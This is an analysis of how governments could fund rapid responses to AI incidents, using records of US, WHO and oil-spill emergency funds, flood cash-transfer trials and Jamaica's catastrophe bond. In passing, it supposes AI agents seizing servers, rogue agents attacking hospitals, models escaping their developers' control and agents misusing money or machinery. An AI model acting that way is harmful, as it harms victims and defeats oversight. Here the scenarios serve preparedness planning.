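Suppose an attack has done $1 million of harm when somebody notices it, and the total doubles daily. The harm reaches $8 million if a team stops the attack after three days and $32 million if it takes five, so a standby contract that brings the team two days sooner prevents $24 million of harm. But if a thief copies a model's weights and hands them to a foreign intelligence service, doing $32 million of harm at once, ending the thief's access on day three instead of day five does not reduce the loss. Two days also matter little to the defensive phase, which lasts for months.

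Doubling also stops once no targets are left. Suppose an attack begins with one hospital, doubles each day and can reach 1,000. By day five it has hit 32 hospitals, and by day nine 512. A team that stops it on day five protects 968 hospitals, one that arrives on day nine protects 488, and one that arrives on day eleven protects none. If the number doubles every hour instead, the attack reaches every hospital within ten hours, and a contract that promises help within a day is useless for containing it. Only measures already running on the hospitals' own systems would help. The speed of the Hugging Face breach suggests that incidents this fast are a practical concern.

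Epidemics and droughts fall between the two extremes. *Dull Disasters?* cites an estimate that responding to Ebola one month earlier could have prevented more than half the cases in Sierra Leone, and another that an early response to an extreme drought is about three times as cost-effective as a late one. Both are estimates of what would have happened under a different response. Experiments on early payment test the benefit of acting early more directly. That benefit also has to outweigh the cost of false alarms.

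### Reserves, credit and insurance

The capacity rule determines how many people an agency should retain, but the agency also needs a way to pay for the rest of the response. Clarke and Dercon advise governments to keep the risk of frequent, smaller losses themselves and to transfer the risk of rare, very large ones. In the usual form of this approach, called risk layering, a government pays for small events from a reserve, for larger ones with a loan agreed in advance, and for the rarest with insurance.

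The reason is the cost of having cash available. Consider three hypothetical kinds of event, each with an average loss of $5 million a year: one costs $10 million and happens every 2 years, another costs $100 million every 20 years, and the third costs $1 billion every 200 years. In this example, money held in reserve forgoes a 4% yearly return. A bank charges 0.5% a year to keep a loan available, plus extra interest totaling a fifth of whatever the government borrows. An insurer charges twice the average loss. The table shows the yearly cost of each arrangement on top of the $5 million in average losses.

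| Event | Reserve | Agreed loan | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million, every 2 years | $0.4 million | $1.05 million | $5 million |
| $100 million, every 20 years | $4 million | $1.5 million | $5 million |
| $1 billion, every 200 years | $40 million | $6 million | $5 million |

With these figures, the reserve is cheapest for the small event, the loan for the medium one and insurance for the large one. A reserve big enough for the worst event would go unused for two centuries on average, whereas an insurer can use the same capital to cover many clients whose disasters don't coincide. *Dull Disasters?* warns against treating the layers as a fixed formula, because prices and contract terms vary so much.

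It is doubtful that the top layer, insurance, would work for AI. An insurer that can't estimate how often an event happens will charge much more than twice the average loss or refuse to cover it. Insurers also rely on disasters staying local, but a flaw in one widely used model could harm clients in many countries on the same day. The lower layers, which cover the first days of a response, do not depend on an insurer agreeing to take the risk.

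### Idle money

A government that sets $100 million aside for AI incidents can't spend it on schools or cancer screening. The economist Steven Shavell describes an alternative in which a government responds to a large loss by cutting other public spending and redirecting the money to those harmed. A rich state can also borrow cheaply. On this view, the rest of the government's budget already serves as a reserve.

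This argument is strong against a large fund in a rich country but weak against a small fund. Redirecting money takes time and lets politicians reopen questions the plan had settled. A reserve for the first weeks costs little to hold. At a 4% return, keeping $20 million in reserve means forgoing $800,000 a year. Retainers tie up even less money, and an agency can lower their real cost by using the people on retainer for exercises and security reviews in quiet months.

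Clarke and Dercon concede that any large reserve also comes under political pressure to pay for other things, and that a contingency fund can turn into a slush fund. Insurance is harder to divert because the government never holds the money.

### Careless companies

Protection against a loss can make people less careful to avoid it, which economists call moral hazard. Suppose a developer could cut its yearly chance of a serious incident from 20% to 5% by spending $2 million a year on security. If the incident would cost the developer $20 million, the spending saves it $3 million a year on average, more than the security costs. If a public fund pays 80% of the cost of an incident, the developer saves only $600,000 and no longer has a financial reason to spend the $2 million. The public then pays most of the cost of incidents that better security would have prevented.

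The effect has been found in other fields. *Dull Disasters?* cites a finding that Dutch farmers who expected government help after a disaster had a significantly lower demand for crop insurance. But demand fell because the farmers expected help, and people can expect help whether or not a fund exists. In *Altruism, the Samaritan's Dilemma, and Government Transfer Policy*, Coate (1995) concludes that poor people may forgo insurance because they count on charity, and that a government can avoid the problem by giving them insurance in advance. AI developers are not poor, so the parallel is loose. Still, a government that would step in anyway does better to set the conditions beforehand, when it can still demand good security in return for its help.

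How much harm a fund does therefore depends on whose costs it pays. If it pays for a developer's own investigation, it directly weakens the incentive in the example. If it sends analysts to a hospital that the developer's agents have attacked, and the hospital could not have made the developer pay, the developer still has almost as much reason to be careful. If the hospital could have sued, the fund can preserve the incentive by recovering its costs from the developer afterwards. The objection is a strong reason to deny free help to large AI companies, but a much weaker reason to deny it to their victims.

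### When nobody knows the odds

The capacity rule requires a probability, and the record of AI incidents is too short to calculate one. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue that governments shouldn't rank AI risks by likelihood, because experts' forecasts disagree by orders of magnitude. Britain's risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away. Even a correct ranking can lead to inadequate preparation. An influenza pandemic topped the British risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for a virus that people without symptoms could spread.

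Researchers call this situation deep uncertainty. Mengesha and colleagues propose that planners collect a wide range of scenarios, ask what a government would need to be able to do in each, and favour capabilities that help in many of them. They describe several rules for choosing, including a "no-regret" rule, under which planners pick whatever is useful in any future and never backfires, and a worst-case rule, under which they make sure the government has every capability that has no substitute. Their pilot ratings of particular capabilities are a first trial of the method.

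The capacity rule helps explain why it makes sense to retain people with broadly useful skills. Suppose ordinary cyberattacks already create a 4% chance each year that an agency will need one more forensic analyst. If *h*/*s* is 5%, AI incidents have to add only one percentage point to justify the retainer. A specialist who is useful only when an AI model escapes its developer's control is worth retaining only if the yearly chance of that event alone reaches 5%. An agency that is very unsure about AI can therefore still be fairly confident about hiring the analyst.

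A planner who sets probabilities aside and counts the scenarios in which a capability helps is still giving each scenario equal weight, so the result depends on who wrote the list. Mengesha and colleagues note that 12 of the 15 scenarios behind an American list of emergency capabilities concerned terrorism. To limit this bias, they vary their own scenarios along axes fixed in advance, such as whether anyone intended the harm. This makes the choice of scenarios easier to inspect, but someone still has to choose the axes. The rules can also conflict. A specialist in containing escaped models might be of no use in most scenarios and indispensable in the worst one, and how much to pay for that specialist depends partly on how much risk a country should accept.

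### What only experience can settle

Most of these arguments assume that the retained analyst turns up, the fund pays on the day its condition is met, and the agency knows what to ask for. If the analyst is busy with another client, the government has paid *h* and still suffers *s*. The arguments also assume that a lack of money or staff would delay the response, which hasn't clearly happened in any AI incident so far.

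Economists can explain why a politician would be tempted to empty a reserve in a quiet year or ignore a trigger in a bad one, but they can't deduce how often this happens. They also can't deduce how much a fund would reduce a developer's spending on security, given that an incident would still damage the developer's reputation. Governments have run disaster funds of this kind for decades, and their accounts record when the money arrived, where it went and whether anyone refilled the fund.

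## Spending records of contingency funds for epidemics, disasters, oil spills and cyberattacks

When the Zika virus reached the United States in 2016, the government's emergency fund for epidemics was almost empty. Officials asked Congress for money during the outbreak and waited seven months to get it. The US fund for cyberattacks, by contrast, held $80 million in September 2025 and had never paid for a response.

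Both funds release money when an official decides that an emergency warrants it, unlike the World Bank's pandemic bonds, which paid out according to a formula. The accounts of these two funds and four similar ones record how officials used that power and what happened when the money ran low.

### Seven months without a Zika budget

Congress created the Public Health Emergency Fund in 1983. The US health secretary can spend from it after declaring a public health emergency. According to KFF Health News' *A FEMA-Like Fund Exists To Fight Zika* (2016), Congress started the fund with $30 million and added money only in 1987 and in 1993, after a hantavirus outbreak. By June 2016 the balance was $57,000. The Nation's *The United States Has an Emergency Fund for Natural Disasters* dates the last appropriation to 2000 and gives the fund's legal limit as $45 million. On either account, as of 2016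 Congress had added no money for at least sixteen years.

The Obama administration therefore had to ask Congress for a special appropriation to fight Zika, a mosquito-borne virus that doctors had linked to birth defects. It requested more than $1.89 billion on 22 February 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Zika Response Funding* (2016). The House of Representatives offered $622 million and the Senate $1.1 billion. A compromise then stalled over side issues, including money for the family planning organisation Planned Parenthood. By the end of September, people were catching the virus in Florida, Puerto Rico and two other US territories. The president signed the final law on 29 September. *The Status of Funding for Zika*, by the health policy research group KFF, puts the total at $1.108 billion.

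In August, while Congress was still arguing, the health secretary declared a public health emergency in Puerto Rico. The declaration met the legal condition for using the fund but made no practical difference.

The response continued in the meantime. In April the administration announced that it had found $589 million in earlier appropriations, according to KFF, and it moved unspent Ebola money to the Zika response. This roughly fits Shavell's argument, since the rest of the budget served as the reserve, but the money came at the expense of other health programmes. Officials had also diverted money that states needed to prepare for other emergencies, and the final law included $44 million to repay the states, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee.

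Congress would still have needed to vote if the fund had been full. The fund's $45 million limit was about 2% of what the administration requested and might have covered some weeks of mosquito control and testing. Much of the final package also went to slow work, such as the $397 million for research, vaccines and diagnostic tests. Zika is strong evidence that a legislature can take seven months to pay for an emergency, but weaker evidence that a small fund would have prevented much harm.

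This kind of problem can be hard to see in budget tables. The final law put $387 million into the Public Health and Social Services Emergency Fund, which has a very similar name but is an ordinary account that Congress fills for particular purposes. Anyone checking whether a country has an emergency fund needs to look at the fund's balance and spending rules.

### A reserve that had money in it

In 2018 Congress created a second reserve, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency. The reserve started with $50 million with no expiry date, according to the U.S. Code's *Infectious Diseases Rapid Response Reserve Fund* entry. Congress has added money to the reserve in most years since.

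The trigger is also easier to meet. The health secretary can release money after declaring a public health emergency or after deciding that an infectious disease emergency is likely to occur imminently and could affect national security or Americans' health. Officials can therefore spend before they know how bad an outbreak will be.

COVID-19 was the fund's first large test. The CDC announced the first confirmed US case on 21 January 2020, and four days later the health department told Congress that it might use up to $105 million from the reserve. The secretary didn't declare a public health emergency until 31 January, so under the older fund's rule he would have had to wait for the money or declare an emergency sooner. Congress passed its first COVID-19 spending law, worth about $8.3 billion, on 6 March. The reserve had provided money for part of the six weeks between the first confirmed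 case and that law, but the amount was a little over 1% of what the law provided.

The worst problem of those six weeks was a faulty component in the CDC's first test kits, which left many state laboratories unable to use them. The agency had the funds to make tests, but it had relied on one design and had no good substitute ready. Hugging Face was in a similar position when commercial models refused to read its logs.

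Congress refilled the reserve with $300 million in the March law and another $300 million later that month. A later budget record, reproduced in the public database OpenOMB, lists about $639 million available. Deposits have since shrunk. CDC budget tables show $25 million a year for 2025 and 2026 and no request for 2027. Skipping a deposit does little damage while the balance is large, but the older fund also declined through years when nobody saw an urgent need to add to it.

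### Half a million dollars within a day

The WHO's member states set up the Contingency Fund for Emergencies in 2015, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. Governments contribute voluntarily, and the WHO decides when to spend. According to the WHO's *Allocations*, the fund's main advantage is that it can release money within 24 hours of a request. When the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an Ebola outbreak on 8 May 2018, the WHO announced a release of $1 million the same day.

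Most releases are smaller than that. WHO's *Contingency Fund for Emergencies (CFE)* lists $500,000 for a humanitarian crisis in Ethiopia in October 2026 and, in November, $450,000 for cholera in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and $210,470 for cholera in Zambia. WHO also released $500,000 for the Ebola epidemic that it declared a global emergency in May 2026. These sums pay for laboratory work, supplies and travel while larger donors decide what to give.

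In May 2026 the WHO allocated $50,000 to investigate an undiagnosed respiratory illness. This was one of the smallest releases, but it is the most instructive for AI because the WHO could fund the investigation before anyone had established the cause. An AI fund would also need to be able to pay for investigations of incidents whose cause is unknown.

The amounts would have to be larger for AI incidents, though. OpenAI's log search alone used computing power worth an estimated $4 million or more, eight times a typical WHO release. Half a million dollars could pay for a forensic team for a few weeks, but an agency would need to arrange computing power separately.

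Releasing the fund's money has been much easier than replacing it. The fund received $22 million in 2024, according to WHO's review of that year, *Contingency Fund for Emergencies* (2025). In 2025 it released nearly $30 million for 24 emergencies but received only $10.6 million, according to WHO's annual report, *Contingency fund for emergencies*. In the first half of 2026, WHO released more than $10 million for 12 emergencies. Governments and the UN Foundation had given or pledged over $17 million by then, but WHO's *Contingency Fund for Emergencies* (2026) still describes the balance as "critically low". Contributions for the year had reached $19.5 million by 16 November.

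A few donors determine how much there is to spend. According to the amounts in WHO's *Contributions*, Norway, Ireland and Canada gave almost nine-tenths of the 2025 money. Germany gave $110,081 that year and $2.3 million the next. France and Britain are not listed as 2025 donors, but gave $1.7 million and $1.3 million respectively in 2026. An emergency planner could not have predicted these changes from the number of outbreaks.

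Besides contributions, the fund receives unspent money from country teams, and the WHO can repay the fund when donors later support a particular response. WHO's anniversary website, *CFE*, reports ten-year totals of $445 million allocated and $342 million contributed. If those figures are right, about $100 million must have come back to the fund and gone out again. Repayment depends on an emergency attracting donors, and a minor outbreak that responders stop in its first week probably attracts very few.

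### What FEMA stops paying for

The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) runs the Disaster Relief Fund, which is more than a thousand times larger than the WHO's yearly contributions. The president's 2027 budget request includes $28.4 billion for the fund, according to GovWin IQ's *Department of Homeland Security FY 2027 Budget Request Highlights*. Under the Stafford Act of 1988, the president releases the money by declaring an emergency or a major disaster, usually after a state governor asks. Critics have long suspected political bias in these declarations.

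The president can declare an emergency before any damage occurs. George W. Bush did so for Louisiana on 27 August 2005, two days before Hurricane Katrina hit the state. The federal response was still slow because it lacked buses, supplies and a working chain of command.

Congress approved $10.5 billion within four days of Hurricane Katrina's landfall and another $51.8 billion the following week. The contrast with the slower Zika vote suggests that the wait for funding depends heavily on how visible the harm is. Television viewers could see people stranded on roofs in New Orleans, whereas many Zika infections caused no symptoms and the birth defects appeared months later. The theft of an AI model's weights would look more like Zika at first, since there might be no visible harm until someone used them.

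FEMA also has a rule for when the fund runs low, called Immediate Needs Funding. It stops committing money to most long-term rebuilding, such as replacing a school that flooded two years earlier, and keeps what remains for saving lives and helping survivors. FEMA did this for about five weeks from late August 2023, until Congress added $16 billion, and again from 7 August to 1 October 2024. Hurricane Helene struck during the second period, and FEMA could still pay for the emergency response.

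Postponing payments for older disasters protects people in the newest one but delays recovery for everyone still rebuilding. A town that has hired a builder may have to suspend work or borrow. The approach is still a sensible way to handle a shortfall, because FEMA has decided beforehand which payments can wait. A fund for AI incidents could likewise give containment priority over months of patching. The WHO fund has little it can postpone, because nearly everything it pays for is urgent.

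Another advantage of FEMA's budget is that since 2011 Congress has used average disaster spending over earlier years to decide how much extra money to allow. This would be hard to copy for an AI fund, which would have no past spending to average.

The fund's money also has no expiry date. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes FEMA, was partially shut down for weeks in 2026 during a budget dispute. Money already in the Disaster Relief Fund remains legally available during such a dispute, while an agency that depends on yearly appropriations may have to send staff home. If an incident began during a shutdown, that availability could matter more than the size of the fund.

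It is unclear how much of the Disaster Relief Fund would be available for an AI incident. The legal definition of a major disaster covers natural catastrophes, as well as fires, floods and explosions from any cause. An attack that stopped hospital computers without causing a fire, flood or explosion would probably have to qualify as an "emergency" instead. The law initially limits aid to $5 million per emergency. The president can exceed that limit if the danger continues, but must report to Congress.

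### A clean-up fund that bills the polluter

Oil spills have the most complete emergency funding arrangement. After the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which gave the government a working Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund. A tax on each barrel of oil provides much of its income. The president can use $50 million a year from the fund for emergencies without a new appropriation, and the Coast Guard can advance up to $100 million more if that runs out.

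A federal on-scene coordinator spends the emergency money. This is usually a Coast Guard officer on the coast or an Environmental Protection Agency official inland. The coordinator requests a project number and a spending ceiling from the Coast Guard's funds centre through an online system, and can then hire clean-up firms, many of which have already agreed terms with the Coast Guard. Money and contractors can therefore be available on the day somebody finds the oil, and a small spill never needs a minister's attention.

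This works partly because the trigger is easy to recognise. Oil must have reached navigable water or nearby shoreline, or there must be a substantial threat that it will. Federal rules treat even a visible sheen as a harmful amount. The coordinator doesn't need to know whose oil it is, and the fund pays for "mystery spills", whose source nobody has traced.

When the government identifies a polluter, it bills the owner or operator, who is liable even without proof of negligence. Liability is capped, except in cases such as gross negligence. This liability is the safeguard against moral hazard described earlier, but it fails when the source is unknown or the owner is bankrupt. Other oil companies then bear the cost through the tax.

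The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded on 20 April 2010, killing eleven workers, and its well leaked into the Gulf of Mexico for almost three months. BP could afford to pay, accepted that it had to, and reimbursed the government's costs. But an accounting rule sent the repayments to the main part of the trust fund, not the emergency part that responders were spending from. The emergency part nearly ran out while the main part had plenty of money. Congress had to change the law on 15 June so the Coast Guard could take repeated advances of up to $100 million for this spill.

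Congress has also let the tax lapse several times, including for all of 2019. The fund kept working because it had built up a balance of several billion dollars. A fund financed by a new levy on AI developers would have no such balance in its first years, so a lapse then would do more damage.

Under oil spill law, an owner can escape liability if a stranger caused the spill and the owner took due care. If a foreign intelligence service stole an AI developer's weights, the developer would surely ask for the same defence. If the law granted it, a fund could seldom recover the cost of a weight leak except from developers with poor security. That might be fair and would reward good security, but the levy would then have to cover most of the cost.

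### Eighty million dollars for a declaration nobody made

The US Cyber Response and Recovery Fund is the closest existing equivalent to a fund for AI incidents. The Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021 created it and provided $20 million a year for five years. CISA can use it to analyse malware, search networks for intruders and repair systems, including those of private companies. It can also give grants for new equipment or contract staff.

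The Secretary of Homeland Security must first declare a "significant incident". The U.S. Code requires that the incident has occurred or is likely to occur imminently, that it is likely to do demonstrable harm to national security, the economy, public health or certain other national interests, and that other available resources are likely to be insufficient. The secretary must consult the National Cyber Director and can't delegate the decision. A declaration lasts for up to 120 days, can be renewed, and must appear in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, within 72 hours.

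There is no sign that any secretary has ever made one. The White House's *Department of Homeland Security* (2026), part of the 2027 budget, shows that the fund held $60 million at the start of the 2025 financial year, received another $20 million during it, and held $80 million when it ended on 30 September 2025. That balance equals four yearly instalments of $20 million, so the fund had spent nothing on responding to incidents since it began.

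More detailed records support this. OpenOMB's *Cybersecurity Response and Recovery Fund* (2025) shows $19.95 million of the 2022 money carried forward unused into the 2026 financial year, and OMB (2025), from the White House budget office, shows the same for the 2023 money. The remaining $50,000 of each $20 million instalment goes to the department's inspector general to oversee the spending, and this oversight is the only thing the appropriation has clearly paid for so far.

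Serious incidents occurred during those years. In February 2024 criminals attacked Change Healthcare, a company that handles payments between American hospitals, pharmacies and insurers. The disruption lasted for weeks and left some clinics struggling to pay their staff. The attack almost certainly did demonstrable harm to the economy or public health, so the requirement that other resources be insufficient is a likelier obstacle to a declaration. CISA committed $2.1 billion from its main operating account in 2025, over 25 times the fund's balance, and a secretary who declared that this wasn't enough would have to justify the claim to Congress. Officials may also prefer to avoid a declaration because the public would take it as a sign that the incident is serious.

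But the threshold doesn't fully explain why the money is unspent. The same law allows the secretary to sign standby contracts with incident responders before any declaration and pay for them from the fund. Through September 2025, the department had not used the fund for this. At the illustrative price of $50,000 per responder per year used for the capacity rule above, one instalment would have kept 400 responders on retainer for a year.

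Part of the delay came from the budget office, which must release money to an agency after Congress appropriates it, a step known as apportionment. In November 2022 the office barred spending until five business days after the department submitted a final plan for how the fund would work, according to OpenOMB's *Cybersecurity Response and Recovery Fund* (2022). It was reasonable to ask for a plan, but a year had passed since the law created the fund. If a major attack had come then, responders could have met the legal trigger and still had no access to the money. The records for the 2026 financial year no longer include that condition.

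In its April budget, the White House estimated that CISA would commit $20 million in the 2026 financial year, under a heading for advisory and assistance services. This could mean standby contracts or be a placeholder, and an April estimate does not show whether any money was spent. The fund had about $100 million available for 2026, including its fifth and last instalment, so about $80 million would remain if CISA committed the estimated amount. The budget provides no new money for 2027.

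The money expires on 30 September 2028, and under the U.S. Code the powers end on 15 November 2028. Unless Congress acts, a secretary could still declare a significant incident in the last six weeks but could no longer commit the original money to it.

CSC 2.0's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) nevertheless counts the fund as a recommendation that Congress has implemented. CSC 2.0 continues the work of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which proposed the fund, and its report tracks laws rather than results. The report also criticises a draft national plan for cyber incidents for leaving unclear what federal, state and private organisations should each do. That criticism may be more important, because Clarke and Dercon's warning that finance needs a plan applies directly to a fund with $80 million and no settled division of labour.

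Staff may be scarcer than money. The White House budget would cut CISA's directly funded workforce by 23% in 2027, from 3,294 to 2,528 full-time positions. Some of the fund could pay for contractors in an emergency, but CISA staff would still have to choose them, brief them and check their work.

The theft of an AI model's weights from a company's servers could meet the test, because federal law defines an incident broadly enough to include the loss of confidential information. The law excludes national security systems and certain military and intelligence systems. The July 2026 breach at Hugging Face probably would not have qualified, because private staff and contractors contained it. An incident in which an AI agent misused money or machinery without compromising any computer system might fall outside the definition.

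Unlike a polluter billed after an oil spill, a developer whose agents caused an incident would also have no duty under this law to refill the fund. The law allows CISA to help a company in return for repayment, but the only repayments it lists as going into the fund come from federal agencies.

### Small sums move faster

| Fund | Legal basis | Who releases money | Size | Speed | When money runs low |
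|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Health Emergency Fund | Public Health Service Act (1983 amendment) | Health secretary, after a declaration | $57,000 in June 2016 | No useful release for Zika | Officials waited seven months for Congress |
| CDC reserve | Appropriations law (2018) | Health secretary, on a declaration or an imminent threat | $50 million at first, later about $639 million | Notice to Congress four days after the first US COVID-19 case | Congress added $600 million in March 2020 |
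| WHO contingency fund | World Health Assembly decision (2015) | WHO | $19.5 million contributed in 2026 by mid-November | Often within 24 hours | WHO appeals to donors |
| Disaster Relief Fund | Stafford Act (1988) | President | $28.4 billion requested for 2027 | Sometimes before a storm lands | FEMA postpones rebuilding |
| Oil spill fund, emergency part | Oil Pollution Act (1990) | On-scene coordinator | $50 million a year, plus advances | Same day for small spills | Coast Guard takes an advance; special law in 2010 |
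| Cyber Response and Recovery Fund | Infrastructure law (2021) | Secretary of Homeland Security only | $80 million in September 2025 | No known release for an incident | Has not happened |

The two funds that routinely pay within a day, at the WHO and the Coast Guard, let officials below the level of a president or minister commit modest sums. A mistake would lose little money, so these officials can act before they are certain. The Disaster Relief Fund can pay out far more money just as fast, but it has decades of practice, and hurricanes give several days' warning. The cyber fund is fairly small, yet it requires a cabinet-level decision and a public announcement even for a first payment to a forensic firm.

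A fund could combine the approaches by letting an official on call release, say, up to $1 million to investigate, and a minister release more once the investigators had reported. The cyber law partly does this by allowing standby contracts, but it has no small first payment for an incident that still looks ambiguous. Officials might release the small sum too often. At $1 million each, ten false alarms a year would cost $10 million, half of one cyber fund instalment, which seems tolerable if a missed incident could do hundreds of millions of dollars in damage.

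How reliably a fund is refilled has little to do with how well it performs. The WHO fund pays out quickly but is often short of money. The cyber fund has sat unused, yet it received every payment on schedule because Congress had approved all five instalments at once. This kind of advance commitment looks like the most reliable protection against the slow neglect that emptied the Public Health Emergency Fund, but it lasts only until the final instalment, and it also shields an unused fund from scrutiny.

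### What a payment date leaves out

Help may arrive some time after a fund releases money. In US budgeting, an agency first makes an obligation, which is a legal commitment to pay, and the payment, or outlay, may follow months later. The White House estimate for the cyber fund in 2026 is $20 million in obligations but only $4 million in outlays. Neither figure shows when an analyst starts work. Similarly, the WHO's 24 hours end when it releases the money, and a laboratory team may still have to travel.

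It is even harder to tell from the accounts how much harm the spending prevented. The WHO reports that rapid funding let it support Ethiopia's government at the start of a Marburg virus outbreak, which the country declared over in January 2026. The money may well have saved lives, but some outbreaks end quickly with little outside help, and nobody can observe how the same outbreak would have gone if the money had arrived a month later. Comparing outbreaks that received money with outbreaks that didn't could even make an effective fund appear to worsen epidemics, because the WHO tends to fund responses to the more dangerous ones.

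An idle fund is just as hard to judge. If no one draws on it for four years, the threshold may be too high, or other budgets may have been enough. Congress anticipated part of this problem in the cyber law, which requires a report on how the money affected the recovery within 180 days of every declaration. No declaration has been made, so there has been nothing to evaluate. The closest evidence on the value of early money comes from programmes that paid some households before a flood or drought and similar households later or not at all.

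## Experiments and payout records: money released by formula

In July 2020 the World Food Programme (WFP), a UN agency, sent cash to 23,434 poor households along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh because a flood forecast had passed a threshold that the agency and its partners had set in advance. On 4 July forecasters put the chance of a one-in-five-year flood above 50%, and WFP began phoning households to check their details. On 11 July the forecast water level exceeded the government's danger mark by 0.85 metres, which triggered the payments. More than half of the households had the money on 14 July, three days before the predicted peak. After the 2019 floods, similar aid arrived 100 days after the peak.

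Pople, Hill and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of the money in *The Importance of Being Early?*. WFP had time to contract only one mobile payment company, bKash, so households on the same lists without a working bKash account got nothing and became the comparison group. Each transfer covered about two weeks of food. Three months later, children in the households that got cash were 5% more likely to have eaten at least three meals the day before, and adults reported 18.7% higher life satisfaction. In a second survey, these households were 62% less likely to recall going a whole day without food during the flood. They had also moved people and livestock to safety more often and lost fewer assets. The improvement in adults' diets was too small to distinguish from chance, according to the paper's appendix.

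The study wasn't randomised, and families with a working account may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure. More importantly for judging speed, the comparison households received no transfer at all, so the study can't show how much of the benefit came from sending the cash early. It is still good evidence that cash helps in a flood.

### The same money, a month apart

*Fast Action for Floods* (Christian, Dunsch and colleagues, 2025) directly tested the effect of payment timing. The study randomly assigned 138 villages in Nepal and 300 in Bangladesh to receive a single payment either around the flood's peak or later. The later payment came roughly six weeks after the peak in Nepal and a month after it in Bangladesh. Both groups received the same amount, about $115 in Nepal and $41 in Bangladesh.

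Before the late group received its money, the early group scored 2.4% higher on a standard measure of diet and 6.8% lower on a measure of desperate steps such as skipping meals. Its members were also less depressed (by 0.1 standard deviations) and more satisfied with their lives (by 0.18). These differences disappeared once both groups had been paid. In Bangladesh, a third group waited about two months for its payment, and shortly before it was paid, the early group was still eating better. The early payment therefore helped somewhat at the worst time, but left recipients neither better nor worse off later.

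In north-east Nigeria, a randomised evaluation by the International Rescue Committee also found better results from cash paid before a flood than from cash paid afterwards. Households paid early invested more in productive assets, an effect the Nepal and Bangladesh trial didn't find.

A government can't learn from this evidence how often a forecast would send money to the wrong place. Christian and colleagues chose the recipients in both groups before the flooding, and both countries then had a severe flood. A programme that pays on forecasts every year will sometimes pay people who are not flooded.

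### A rainfall line in Mexico

Mexico's disaster fund, Fonden, provides evidence about public spending on repairs. Under rules dating from 2004, a state governor requested help after heavy rain, and the national water commission then checked the rainfall at each municipality's weather station. A municipality qualified if the rain reached the 90th percentile of that station's historical record, so two towns could suffer almost the same storm and only one would qualify.

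del Valle, de Janvry and Sadoulet (2020), in *Rules for Recovery*, used this cut-off to compare municipalities on either side of it. Satellite images of lights at night stood in for economic activity, which Mexico doesn't measure well for small areas. For a year after a disaster, eligible municipalities were 6% brighter than ineligible ones.

An earlier version of the study, *Insuring Growth* (de Janvry, del Valle and Sadoulet, 2016), shows how the comparison works. Crossing the line didn't guarantee money, and some towns below it qualified because of other hazards. It raised the chance of funding from about 60% to 80% in the raw data, and by 13 to 19 percentage points in the main estimates. The researchers therefore calculated

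effect of funding = jump in brightness at the line ÷ jump in the chance of funding.

A 4% jump in brightness alongside a 16-point jump in the chance of funding implies that the funding itself raised brightness by about a quarter. Brightness changes much more than output, so this translates into only 2 to 4% more economic growth over the following year. The estimate was barely statistically significant. Average benefits were 1.5 to 2.9 times costs, depending on the method, but the chance that benefits exceeded costs was only 66 to 80%.

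Municipalities did not cluster just above the line, so local politicians probably weren't tampering with the rain gauges. The comparison towns could still get ordinary reconstruction money at officials' discretion, so the study tests funding by rule against funding by discretion.

The rainfall figure only made a town eligible for money. A committee then inspected the damage and costed the repairs, and in about 80% of cases the money was authorised within three months. The gain in brightness peaked 15 months after the disaster and had gone by 20 months, as other towns caught up. Fonden's rules also protected the money from political favouritism, according to del Valle and colleagues, but they didn't stop Mexico's Congress from voting in October 2020 to abolish the trust that held the fund.

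### Why household results may not carry over

A family with $41 can buy rice that afternoon from any of several shops. A hospital with rogue agents in its network can't hire a forensic analyst as easily, because few people have the skills and a new analyst needs permission to enter the systems. If many victims receive cash at once, much of it will go on higher prices for analysts' work.

The timescales are also very different. In the randomised trial, "early" meant about a month sooner, whereas the agents took over Hugging Face's servers within hours. No cash trial has measured the value of saving a few hours. Speed may well matter more against a spreading attack than in a flood, but establishing that would require evidence about attacks.

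The results apply better to victims' other needs than to containment, where contracts and access matter more than cash. Early cash would have helped the clinics that ran short of money after the Change Healthcare attack, as it helped families along the Jamuna. The months of rebuilding that Fonden funded are a reasonable parallel for the long defensive phase after a leak of model weights.

### How a catastrophe bond works

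A government can also pay investors to promise it money. The World Bank priced Jamaica's newest catastrophe bond on 18 May, replacing one that had paid out after Hurricane Melissa (World Bank, 2026). *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (World Bank, 2026) gives the new bond's terms.

1. Investors buy $200 million of bonds from the World Bank, which signs a matching insurance agreement with Jamaica.
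2. Jamaica pays the World Bank a premium, and the investors earn a margin of 6.75% a year for taking the risk.
3. If no qualifying hurricane comes within four years, the investors get their $200 million back.
4. If one does, Jamaica receives between 30% and 100% of the $200 million and the investors lose that amount.

To qualify, a hurricane must cross one of 19 boxes on a map of the area around Jamaica while its central pressure is below the limit set for that box. Stronger storms have lower central pressure. An outside firm does the calculation, and nobody has to survey the damage.

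The margin is $13.5 million a year. The expected payout is 2.48% a year, or about $5 million, so the protection costs around 2.7 times what it pays out on average. The yearly chance of any payout is 3.86%, so Jamaica has about an 85% chance of receiving nothing over four years.

Investors accept such a deal partly because they don't have to trust the insured party's account of its losses. According to *Design and pricing of a transparent parametric-modeled loss CAT bond* (2026), payments based on physical measurements reduce moral hazard but leave more basis risk than payments based on modelled losses. A bond that repaid actual losses would have less basis risk but more moral hazard, since the insured party could be careless or inflate its claims.

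### Two hurricanes and a drought

Hurricane Beryl passed just south of Jamaica in July 2024 and caused damage estimated at 1.1% of the country's GDP. The government's earlier $150 million bond paid nothing. Artemis, a news site covering catastrophe bonds, reported a central pressure of 959 millibars as the storm brushed the coast, rising to 965 as it weakened. Meenan writes in *Hurricane Beryl* that the bond narrowly missed a $45 million payout.

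Critics pointed to investors' high returns, which Fortune's *Hurricane Beryl didn't trigger a catastrophe bond* (2024) put at around 15% on average, after 20% in 2023. The Bretton Woods Project, a campaign group, objected in *Jamaica's World Bank-brokered catastrophe bond fails to pay* (2024) to the "extremely specific" trigger and the cost to countries already short of cheap finance.

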